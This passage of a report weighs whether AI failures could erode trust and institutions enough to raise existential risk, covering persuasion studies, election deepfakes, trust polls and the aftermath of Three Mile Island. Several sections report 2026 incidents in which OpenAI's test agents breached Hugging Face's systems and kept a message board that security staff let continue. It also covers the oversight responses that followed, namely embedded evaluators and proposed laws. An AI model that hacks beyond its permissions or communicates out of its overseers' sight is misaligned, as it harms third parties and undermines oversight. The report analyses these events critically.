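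The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on basic income, those effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so. Even users who saw its arguments shifted only slightly, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a debate.

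Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that a chatbot also persuades people less when they think it is biased. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a model trained by a company for persuasion might be more persuasive. Still, the large effects from the laboratory now look like an upper limit on how much chatbots persuade people who use them for their own purposes.

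### The skeptics and the 2026 midterms

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people already had access to far more misinformation than they wanted, so a larger supply would change little. Better-looking fakes would add little because crude ones already worked on people who wanted to believe them, and there was little evidence that personalized messages were especially effective. In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic Yet*, add that alarm about AI distracts from bigger threats to elections, such as laws and practices that keep people from voting.

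Later research supports much of what the skeptics argued. It found that personalization added little and that crude fakes did as much harm as sophisticated ones. But the skeptics wrote when AI was still a novelty in campaigns. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Many of the ads included no disclosure that they used AI (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

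The AI-generated ads don't seem to have achieved much. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, points out that James Talarico won his Senate race in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Groups linked to the Republicans paid for 90% of the ads, and Republicans lost badly that year for many reasons. Nobody knows how they would have done without the ads, which may have narrowed Talarico's win.

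Safeguards did little to help. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Voters therefore can't rely on most of these chatbots to tell them whether a video is real. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials also lack the money and coordination to deal with AI.

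The two foreign operations that OpenAI described in October 2026 were small but more worrying than the ads. Ahmed reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories, which small and medium-sized news outlets published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic". According to The Record, the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The center was apparently staffed by local people who did not know whom they were working for. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

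The Record reported that the Iranians' AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention, as the skeptics would expect. The articles did better because real outlets lent them credibility. This is a different problem from a flood of fake videos. If the newspaper in the example vouched for 30% of fakes instead of 5%, a viewer could be only 87.5% confident in a video it backed, and would have no way of knowing the paper had become less reliable.

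As of the end of 2026, nobody has shown that AI fakes changed the result of a major election, so the skeptics' main conclusion still holds. Their argument that a larger supply of misinformation has little effect without more demand for it is weaker, because it assumes that people choose what to believe from sources they already know. An operation that gets its stories into those sources does not need to create new demand.

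### General distrust, or a move to known sources

The evidence so far supports a move to known sources more than general distrust, though only among people who already have a source they rely on. Reminding people about fakes lowers their trust in news very slightly, and Campante and colleagues found no sign of the effect in their later sample. Politicians who dismiss evidence as fake benefit from doing so, but they do not clearly damage trust in the media. These effects fall far short of the breakdown of public debate in Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario.

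The evidence that people move to known sources is better but narrow, because it comes mostly from one newspaper and its most loyal readers. A person who trusts no newspaper has none to turn to. In the example, such a person stays at 70%, or at 54% once the politician has denied everything, and could reasonably believe whichever side they already preferred. The commenters in Sudan behaved much like this. They accepted or rejected recordings according to their politics, though they had not given up on the truth.

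A known source is also not always reliable. If half a country checks videos with a careful newspaper and the other half with a partisan channel that vouches for everything on its own side, each half may feel well informed and report in surveys that it trusts its news more than before. The two halves would still disagree about whether a politician in a video took a bribe. None of these experiments tested for such a split. Researchers could look for one by giving the AI quiz to people who do not subscribe to any newspaper and recording where they go for news afterwards.

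## Whether lost trust could bring down institutions and civilization

Lost trust threatens civilization only if distrust stops institutions from working and broken institutions then make a permanent catastrophe more likely. Even if citizens cannot agree on whether a politician took a bribe, their country may still collect taxes, hold elections and run hospitals. Researchers have plenty of evidence about how distrustful people behave, but nobody has observed a permanent catastrophe, so the case for the second step relies on arithmetic and on what happened after past collapses.

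### How distrust could break an institution

Most institutions depend on voluntary cooperation. Suppose a tax office can investigate 2% of taxpayers a year and chooses its targets well. If 1% of people cheat, the office can catch them all. If distrust raises that to 10%, it can catch only a fifth of them, so cheating becomes less risky and more people try it. Distrust could therefore grow for years with little visible harm before causing a lot of harm quickly.

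Elections and courts are more exposed, because they settle disputes only if the losers accept the result. In a September 2026 poll of Americans (AP-NORC, 2026), 34% strongly trusted government certifications of the coming midterm results, 33% trusted them moderately, and 32% had little or no trust in them. The share with strong trust was 40% in 2024, according to *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders, 2026). But most people who doubt an official result do nothing about it. Elections break down when officials refuse to certify the count or people use force to stop them from certifying it. In January 2021, a crowd that believed the presidential election had been stolen stormed the US Capitol, but Congress still certified the result within hours.

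A distrusted agency can also lose skilled staff, because fewer capable people want to work for a body their neighbors despise. Its service then gets worse, which gives the public better reason to distrust it. Staff losses can also come before the distrust. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration closed some agencies and cut others, and Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders suggest that this may have reduced confidence in the executive branch, particularly among Democrats.

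Finally, people who lose trust in an institution may stop using it. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described how Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they had to compete with trucks. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, so the managers felt little pressure to improve. Private schools and security firms can reduce the pressure on public services in the same way, and chatbots may come to do the same for doctors and lawyers. But some services are hard to replace. For example, a chatbot cannot make a landlord pay what he owes a tenant.

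### An argument that needs no failure

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI ruins institutions even when it works as designed. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles of a whole field, such as medicine or law, not a particular hospital or court. Those norms last because people learn them from one another, believe in them and sometimes change them.

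Hartzog and Silbey's first concern is expertise. They think an institution is worse off whether the AI does a task well or badly. If a hospital hands a task to AI and the AI does it well, the staff get out of practice and newcomers no longer learn the task from them. If the AI does it badly, somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

AI also cuts short the arguments through which institutions correct their rules. When an AI filter decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn that her costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason. She cannot challenge the rule without seeing it, so a bad rule survives. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI has no moral courage, unlike Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computer's warning of American missiles and decided not to pass on what proved to be a false alarm.

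Their third concern is isolation. People who use agreeable AI systems get less practice at disagreeing with colleagues, and they may think less of colleagues who rely on AI. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves. Of these workers, 54% came to see the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded to Hartzog and Silbey by asking "relative to what?" He thinks they compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work, according to the abstract reproduced in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* For example, many people cannot afford a lawyer, so without flawed help from AI they would get no legal help.

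Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the debate for Jotwell, admires the article but doubts that AI began the decline. He argues that respect for roles and hierarchy was already weak in 2020, when *New York Times* reporters revolted against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department. He suggests that AI may be "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI critic Gary Marcus praises the argument but would limit it to today's generative AI.

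Some of Hartzog and Silbey's supporting claims are wrong or out of date. They say that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to maintain after its mathematical discoveries of 2026. In a footnote, they blame AI for the false fraud accusations against Dutch parents, although the accusations began years before the tax authorities had a risk model. Neither error undermines their argument about expertise, which may even get stronger as AI improves, because employers will have less reason to train people.

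The larger problem is that Hartzog and Silbey predict institutional collapse without showing that the harms they describe would lead to it. Tired workers and secretive insurers are real problems, but Hartzog and Silbey offer no way to measure how close these bring an institution to collapse. One test would be to compare courts or hospitals that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not, and see whether staff could still do the work without it.

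### Decades of distrust in the United States

In 1964, 77% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. After the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, the figure fell to 36% in 1974 and about a quarter by 1980. It rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, then fell again. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) puts it at 17% in September 2025, and the running average has been below 30% since 2007.

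Trust is no higher in more recent polls. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows in October 2026 for all three branches of government. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* covers 14 institutions, including banks, the police and newspapers. On average, 27% of Americans had a lot of confidence in each, one point above the record low.

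During most of these six decades, a majority of Americans did not trust their government, yet it kept collecting taxes, paying pensions and changing presidents. This is strong evidence against the idea that institutions collapse once trust falls below some modest level.

The long record doesn't show that distrust is harmless. The poll question is vague, and many people seem to answer it according to who is president. Between May 2024 and September 2025, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. A country might cope with this kind of distrust for a long time and still be in danger if people stopped believing the vote count. The record also covers only one country, which is rich and survived. Pew points out that modern opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, so nobody knows whether the high trust of the late 1950s was normal.

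Gallup finds that confidence has declined in steep drops with partial recoveries, so each low tends to be lower than the last. It links the drops to recessions, the Iraq War, sexual abuse by clergy, disputes over Covid policy and political polarization, but not to AI. If AI has had an effect, it would most likely show up in confidence in large technology companies, which fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that trust in the news media rose from 28% to 33% in 2026, the year campaigns spent so heavily on AI-generated ads.

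### What distrustful voters do

National averages cannot show how individuals react when they lose trust. In *Stable or variable distrust?*, van Alebeek, van der Meer and Hakhverdian (2025) studied this using 15 rounds of a Dutch survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2008 and 2023. The 6,455 participants rated their trust in government, parliament, parties and politicians from 0 to 10 and said how they would vote if there were an election that day.

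People with low trust had a 56% chance of choosing an anti-establishment party, compared with 15% for people with high trust. They were also more likely to say they would not vote (13% compared with 3%). In this study, cynics, who distrust politicians whatever they do, behaved almost identically to skeptics, whose trust can change, with a 56% chance of an anti-establishment vote compared with 55% for skeptics. Political theorists have often worried most about cynics and have seen skeptics as healthy for democracy.

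A fall in a person's own trust, whatever level it started from, also made them more likely to abstain or to choose an anti-establishment party. But it made them more likely to support other parties outside the usual governing group too, such as the Greens, which is how elections are supposed to work.

So most distrustful people in the Netherlands intended to vote for someone else rather than give up on democracy. An anti-establishment vote is not necessarily a vote against democratic rules, either. Van Alebeek and colleagues' anti-establishment category includes the radical-right Party for Freedom, but also a party for animal welfare and one for people over 50. The Party for Freedom won the 2023 election, joined a coalition the next year and brought it down in 2025, and the country then held another election.

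The study is limited because it measured what people said they would do, and more of them said they would vote than actually do. Distrust may lead people to anti-establishment parties, but listening to those parties may also make people more distrustful. Dutch voters can also choose among many parties, including new ones. In a two-party system, equally angry voters might take over one of the main parties, which could be more dangerous.

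### Trust during the pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments needed quick cooperation from people who might not trust them. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as income, population density and climate. Countries with more trust in government had fewer infections, as did countries where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted". Among richer countries, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates. Standard ratings of how well a country had prepared for a pandemic did not predict its infection rate.

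Bollyky and colleagues estimated how many COVID-19 infections the world would have had if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark. If trust itself reduced infections, there would have been about 13% fewer with Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer with its level of trust between people. Trust made no clear difference to the share of infected people who died, which depended mostly on age.

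Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that trust was the cause. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and inequality, and either could explain part of the result. The background factors left about 60% of the variation between countries unexplained.

The infection figures are estimates. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that countries with more trust in health workers had more complete Covid data, perhaps because people were more willing to take tests. Raw figures would therefore make low-trust countries look better than they were. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, so their result depends on how good that correction was. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* gives their result some support, reporting that higher social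 trust went with lower Covid mortality within one country.

If the link is real, it supports a limited version of the claim. Low-trust countries had more Covid infections, but their societies did not collapse. Low trust probably made the response worse, and in a deadlier pandemic a difference of this size could mean millions more deaths. But the stronger link was with trust between ordinary people, and there is little evidence that AI failures affect that kind of trust.

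Trust can also recover during a crisis. In the West African Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained pastors, imams and youth leaders to visit households daily and look for cases. Bollyky and colleagues credit the rebuilding of trust with helping to end the epidemic.

### What comes before a breakdown

Researchers who study failing states rarely treat public trust as the main factor. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model of civil wars, coups and other serious instability between 1955 and 2003. It identified more than 80% of the crises two years ahead using only a country's type of government, its infant mortality, armed conflict in neighboring countries and official discrimination against minorities. The risk was highest in partial democracies split into hostile factions.

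This is weaker evidence against the importance of trust than it may seem. Most of these countries had no regular trust surveys for most of the period, so the model could not have included trust. Hostile factions presumably also distrust each other. But the model suggests that a rich and fully democratic country starts at low risk, even if its citizens are unhappy with it.

Studies mostly attribute democratic breakdown to leaders. *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003), by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, examines democracies that fell in Europe between the world wars and in South America in the 1960s and 1970s. It concludes that political and military elites brought them down and that most ordinary people had not turned against democracy. Larry Bartels's *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about Hungary and Poland, where elected leaders began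 removing democratic limits that voters had not asked them to end.

Distrust could still help such leaders. A president who wants to ignore a court will find it easier if half the country already thinks the judges are corrupt. Leaders can create distrust themselves, as Trump did by disputing the 2020 result. If AI failures contribute to a breakdown, they will probably do so by giving someone who already wants to defy an institution a better excuse, such as a court's reliance on a faulty AI system.

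### Distrust as a risk factor

Distrust could be an existential risk factor. Ord borrowed the concept of a risk factor from public health, where smoking and poor diet are risk factors for many diseases. In *The Precipice*, he measures a factor's contribution by how much the total existential risk would fall if the factor were reduced to its minimum. His main example is war between great powers, which could lead countries to build and use more dangerous weapons.

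For distrust, a simple version of the calculation has three parts:

existential risk = chance of a grave shock × chance that the response fails × chance that the failure is permanent

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a grave shock, such as an engineered pandemic, over the coming decades, that the response to such a shock fails 10% of the time, and that 5% of those failures are permanent. The existential risk from such shocks is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05% (one in 2,000). If distrust doubles the share of responses that fail, the risk doubles to 0.1% (one in 1,000), which is still small. Describing this change as a doubling makes it sound far worse than describing it as an increase of 0.05 percentage points, though both are accurate.

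All of these inputs are guesses. The table shows how much the answer changes with lower and higher ones.

| | Low guesses | Middle guesses | High guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grave shock | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that the response fails | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that the failure is permanent | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Existential risk | 0.0025% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Existential risk if distrust doubles failed responses | 0.005% | 0.1% | 3.6% |

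The high guesses give a risk 720 times as large as the low ones, and no available data rule out either set. With the high guesses, distrust adds 1.8 percentage points, which would make it one of the most serious problems in the world. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and guessed that great-power war accounted for about a tenth of that, or more than 1.6 points. His figure for war is over 30 times what distrust adds with the middle guesses.

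The doubling is also a guess, and the Covid study provides only a rough check on it. Suppose that a fall in trust from at least Denmark's level to the world's actual levels would increase failed responses by the same proportion as infections. Lower trust in government would then cause about 15% more failures, and lower trust between people about two-thirds more. With the middle guesses, the risk would rise from 0.05% to 0.057% or 0.084%, respectively. But infections are a poor measure of whether a whole response fails, and a deadlier disease might frighten even distrustful people into cooperating.

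Distrust might also affect the other two parts of the calculation. If it doubled the chance that a shock leads to failure, made a shock slightly more likely (12% instead of 10%) and made recovery slightly harder (6% of failures permanent instead of 5%), the risk would be 0.144%, almost three times the original. Distrust could also reduce the risk, for instance if suspicion of AI companies led to better safety rules.

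These figures are for distrust from every cause. If AI failures caused a tenth of that distrust, and the effect were proportional, they would add 0.005 percentage points of risk in the middle case, or one in 20,000. The polls give little reason to think that AI failures cause even a tenth of distrust now, though their share could grow.

### Whether a collapse would be permanent

The chance that a failure is permanent may be the hardest input to estimate, because civilization as a whole has never collapsed. After regional collapses, people eventually rebuilt. When the western Roman Empire fell, Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands, and western Europe probably had no city of a million again until London reached that size around 1800. Recovery took many centuries, but the collapse was not an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition because it was not permanent.

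Ord points out that isolated peoples have established civilization independently at least seven times. He also cites the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and half of Europe's population without ending European civilization. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that survivors of a modern collapse would start well ahead of the first farmers because they would have libraries, scrap metal, improved crops and the knowledge that a richer society is possible. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed up to 99.99% of people and judged that even these would probably not lead directly to extinction.

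A second industrial revolution is less certain, partly because people have already burned much of the coal that was easy to reach, which MacAskill regards as a serious obstacle. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many ordinary people were better off after ancient empires fell, because they could go back to farming and no longer had to pay taxes. Few people today could feed themselves by farming, and modern states would leave nuclear weapons behind if they collapsed.

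A collapse caused by distrust alone should be among the easier to recover from, because it would leave the people, farmland and machines in place. After its central government fell in 1991, Somalia had no permanent national government until 2012. The violence and hunger were terrible, but trade continued and private companies built a working telephone network. But Somalia also had neighboring countries and foreign aid to draw on, and a worldwide collapse would leave no such outside help.

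The fall of the Soviet Union in the same year is a better example of how a broken institution could endanger everyone. Many of its citizens had stopped believing in the state, and when it broke up, its nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. By 1996 the last three countries had sent theirs to Russia, partly with American money and help. If a civil war had broken out instead, people willing to use the weapons might have gained control of them.

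Even without a collapse, lost trust could also lead to a permanent dictatorship, the inescapable dystopia on Ord's list. People who no longer believe in courts or elections may support a ruler who promises order. Past dictatorships have ended, often because the ruler died or the soldiers refused to shoot. A ruler with AI systems that could watch the population and replace the soldiers might not have to fear either protesters or the army. AI failures could therefore help a dictator gain power, but he would need very reliable AI to keep it this way.

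## Whether failures lead to correction

Every route to collapse or takeover requires people to leave a problem unfixed until it is too late, but people often fix problems in time. After a visible failure, investigators look for the cause, someone takes the blame, and new rules lead to safer practice. Jedlička complained that the stories of slow collapse leave out this kind of response.

Correction depends on four conditions. Someone must notice the failure, and enough people and institutions must survive it to respond. Investigators must find the real cause, and the changes they prompt must last after public attention moves on. Missing any one of these can prevent correction. For example, the Post Office noticed the false shortfalls reported by its Horizon software but blamed the sub-postmasters, so hundreds of prosecutions did not fix the software.

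### How Three Mile Island changed nuclear safety

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. A light in the control room went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

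Before the accident at Three Mile Island, people had noticed and understood a smaller failure of the same kind, but that did not prevent the accident. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the leak in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake could be serious at full power, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

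After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. It found that the operators had made mistakes but traced these to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It also criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for assuming that plants were already safe enough. The NRC then required better training, clearer control rooms, a technical adviser on every shift and emergency plans for the surrounding area. It also expanded a new program that stationed inspectors permanently at the plants.

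Before the end of 1979, the industry had set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that the companies cooperated because another accident at any plant could ruin them all. They also had reason to follow the institute's advice because its grades affected their insurance premiums and the NRC could shut down a plant that ignored it.

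The United States has not had another meltdown at a commercial plant. The typical plant could also deliver almost 90% of its maximum output in 2000, up from about 63% in 1980, although changes in how plants were owned and run contributed to this. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that revealed the damage, partly to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

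### What the correction cost

For more than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no new licenses to run a reactor at full power. The plant's undamaged reactor stayed closed until October 1985. The NRC did not approve construction of a new reactor until 2012, but the accident explains only part of that gap, since utilities had already been canceling orders.

Stricter inspections after the Three Mile Island accident led the Tennessee Valley Authority to shut two nuclear plants in 1985. The economist Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal replaced almost all of the lost electricity, and that average birth weight fell by about 134 grams, or roughly 5%, in the places where coal burning increased most. Studies have found no clear health effects from the radiation released in the accident, so the response may have harmed more people than the meltdown did.

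The response may still have been justified, because nobody can count the meltdowns it prevented, and the two Tennessee Valley plants had serious safety problems of their own. But losing the use of a technology also does harm, which is easy to overlook. If a government reacted to an AI failure by banning an unrelated system that helps doctors find cancer, the resulting deaths would not appear in any list of AI incidents.

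### What companies adopted in 2026

The most concrete change since the loss-of-control incidents is that outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Previously, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If so, giving evaluators access during training addresses a cause of the failure.

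Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It was also in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its findings, which is much better than silence, but readers still have to take METR's word for a lot.

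OpenAI's version is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The program OpenAI announced in November has four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees.

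OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publishing, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is glad that the program exists but concludes that it does not fulfill Altman's promise.

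The NRC's resident inspectors can go anywhere in a nuclear plant without notice, and they answer to a regulator that can shut the plant down. But embedded evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they are examining, and at OpenAI the agreements are short.

Companies have also made promises that they have not yet had to keep. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on September 29 they agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking others. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that six signatories accepted in December. By December 31 they are to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By then,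 a committee of independent board members should also have met to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Voluntary rules worked fairly well for the nuclear industry, but insurers and a strong regulator backed them. AI companies face less pressure of this kind, though the administration has some informal influence over when they release their most advanced models.

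### What governments have only proposed

Most of the stronger measures are still proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on possible EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out Britain's plan for an international agreement in a November 30 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

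| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill, not yet law | Evaluations by independent organizations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, not yet law | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
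| European Commission investigations | The Commission is assessing the companies' replies to its questions; formal proceedings could open in December or January | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |
| Manchester Compact | Britain will seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use |

The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, has a serious weakness in its timing. The government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House.

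The European Commission may be unable to punish the breaches, because they happened during testing and the EU's AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the law applies that broadly. If those lawyers are right, the Commission could punish a failure in a released product but not one that occurred during testing.

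The breaches did not cause all of this activity. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to attack software. The original FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), appeared on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so its sponsors must have written most of it earlier. California had passed its own law on advanced AI in 2025. The link to the breaches is clearer for the evaluators and the White House agreement, which mentions unintended hacking.

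### President Trump and the midterms

President Trump has moved towards safety measures, but not steadily. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed the agreement with the companies and described it as "almost like a constitution, in a way". In October he created a task force on AI. It told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

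Trump now accepts that AI needs some control but prefers promises from companies to binding law, so these statements are less contradictory than they sound. His preference matters because he can veto any of the three bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but AI probably did not decide the result. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had swung votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates who campaigned on AI often talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These issues did not come from the loss-of-control incidents.

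Transformer reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the election while groups that favor safety rules did well, and it judged strong legislation much more likely as a result. Politicians may conclude that supporting regulation is politically safe even if few people based their vote on it.

### Whether small failures are useful warnings

Some people hope that small AI failures will act as warning shots, alarming enough to prompt safeguards before a large failure. Carlsmith's calculation relies on something like this, since his fifth premise implies a 60% chance that people would contain power-seeking AI after it had done a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that chance to 80% would cut his estimate of the total risk from about 5% to about 2.6%.

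The events of 2026 give this view some support. Within about five months, a failure that did modest damage helped bring outsiders into two highly secretive companies. It also gave investigators real records to study, which are more persuasive than an imagined disaster.

Skeptics answer that people may instead get used to small failures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that this happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier shuttle flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in June, when security staff learned of the agents' message board for a second time and the people on call let the test continue.

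A warning can also produce action that is too weak. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the US regulator reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. The agency estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

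Companies may also hide their failures, and some attempts at correction could encourage this. The European Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about breaches that they disclosed themselves. A rival that kept a similar breach secret would not face these questions. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar scheme for AI would need to exclude serious or repeated negligence so that companies could not use reports to escape blame for it.

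Finally, governments may respond to a frightening failure by racing harder to develop AI. The Hugging Face breach showed that AI agents can break into well-defended systems, an ability that alarms the victims but that armies may want. Within a year, the Cuban missile crisis led to a direct line between Washington and Moscow and a treaty limiting nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union also responded by greatly expanding its missile force over the following decade. Trump similarly announced the safety agreement while promising a rapid expansion of data centers.

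The response in 2026 was faster than pessimists might have expected, but it was easy to reverse. A better test will come when an evaluator finds a problem that would delay the release of a profitable model, because none of the voluntary commitments clearly requires a company to wait.

### Failures that nobody can learn from

Yudkowsky and Soares's point about practice implies that correction can prevent an unsurvivable failure only if smaller failures come first and people learn enough from them in time.

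Suppose there is one small failure a year, and people have an 80% chance of completing each of three steps: noticing it, finding its cause and making lasting changes. The chance of a full correction is then about 51% a year. If there is also a 5% chance each year of an unsurvivable failure until the correction happens, the unsurvivable failure would come first about 9% of the time. If each step had only a 50% chance of success, the unsurvivable failure would come first about 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is dangerous to rely on correction even when it usually works.

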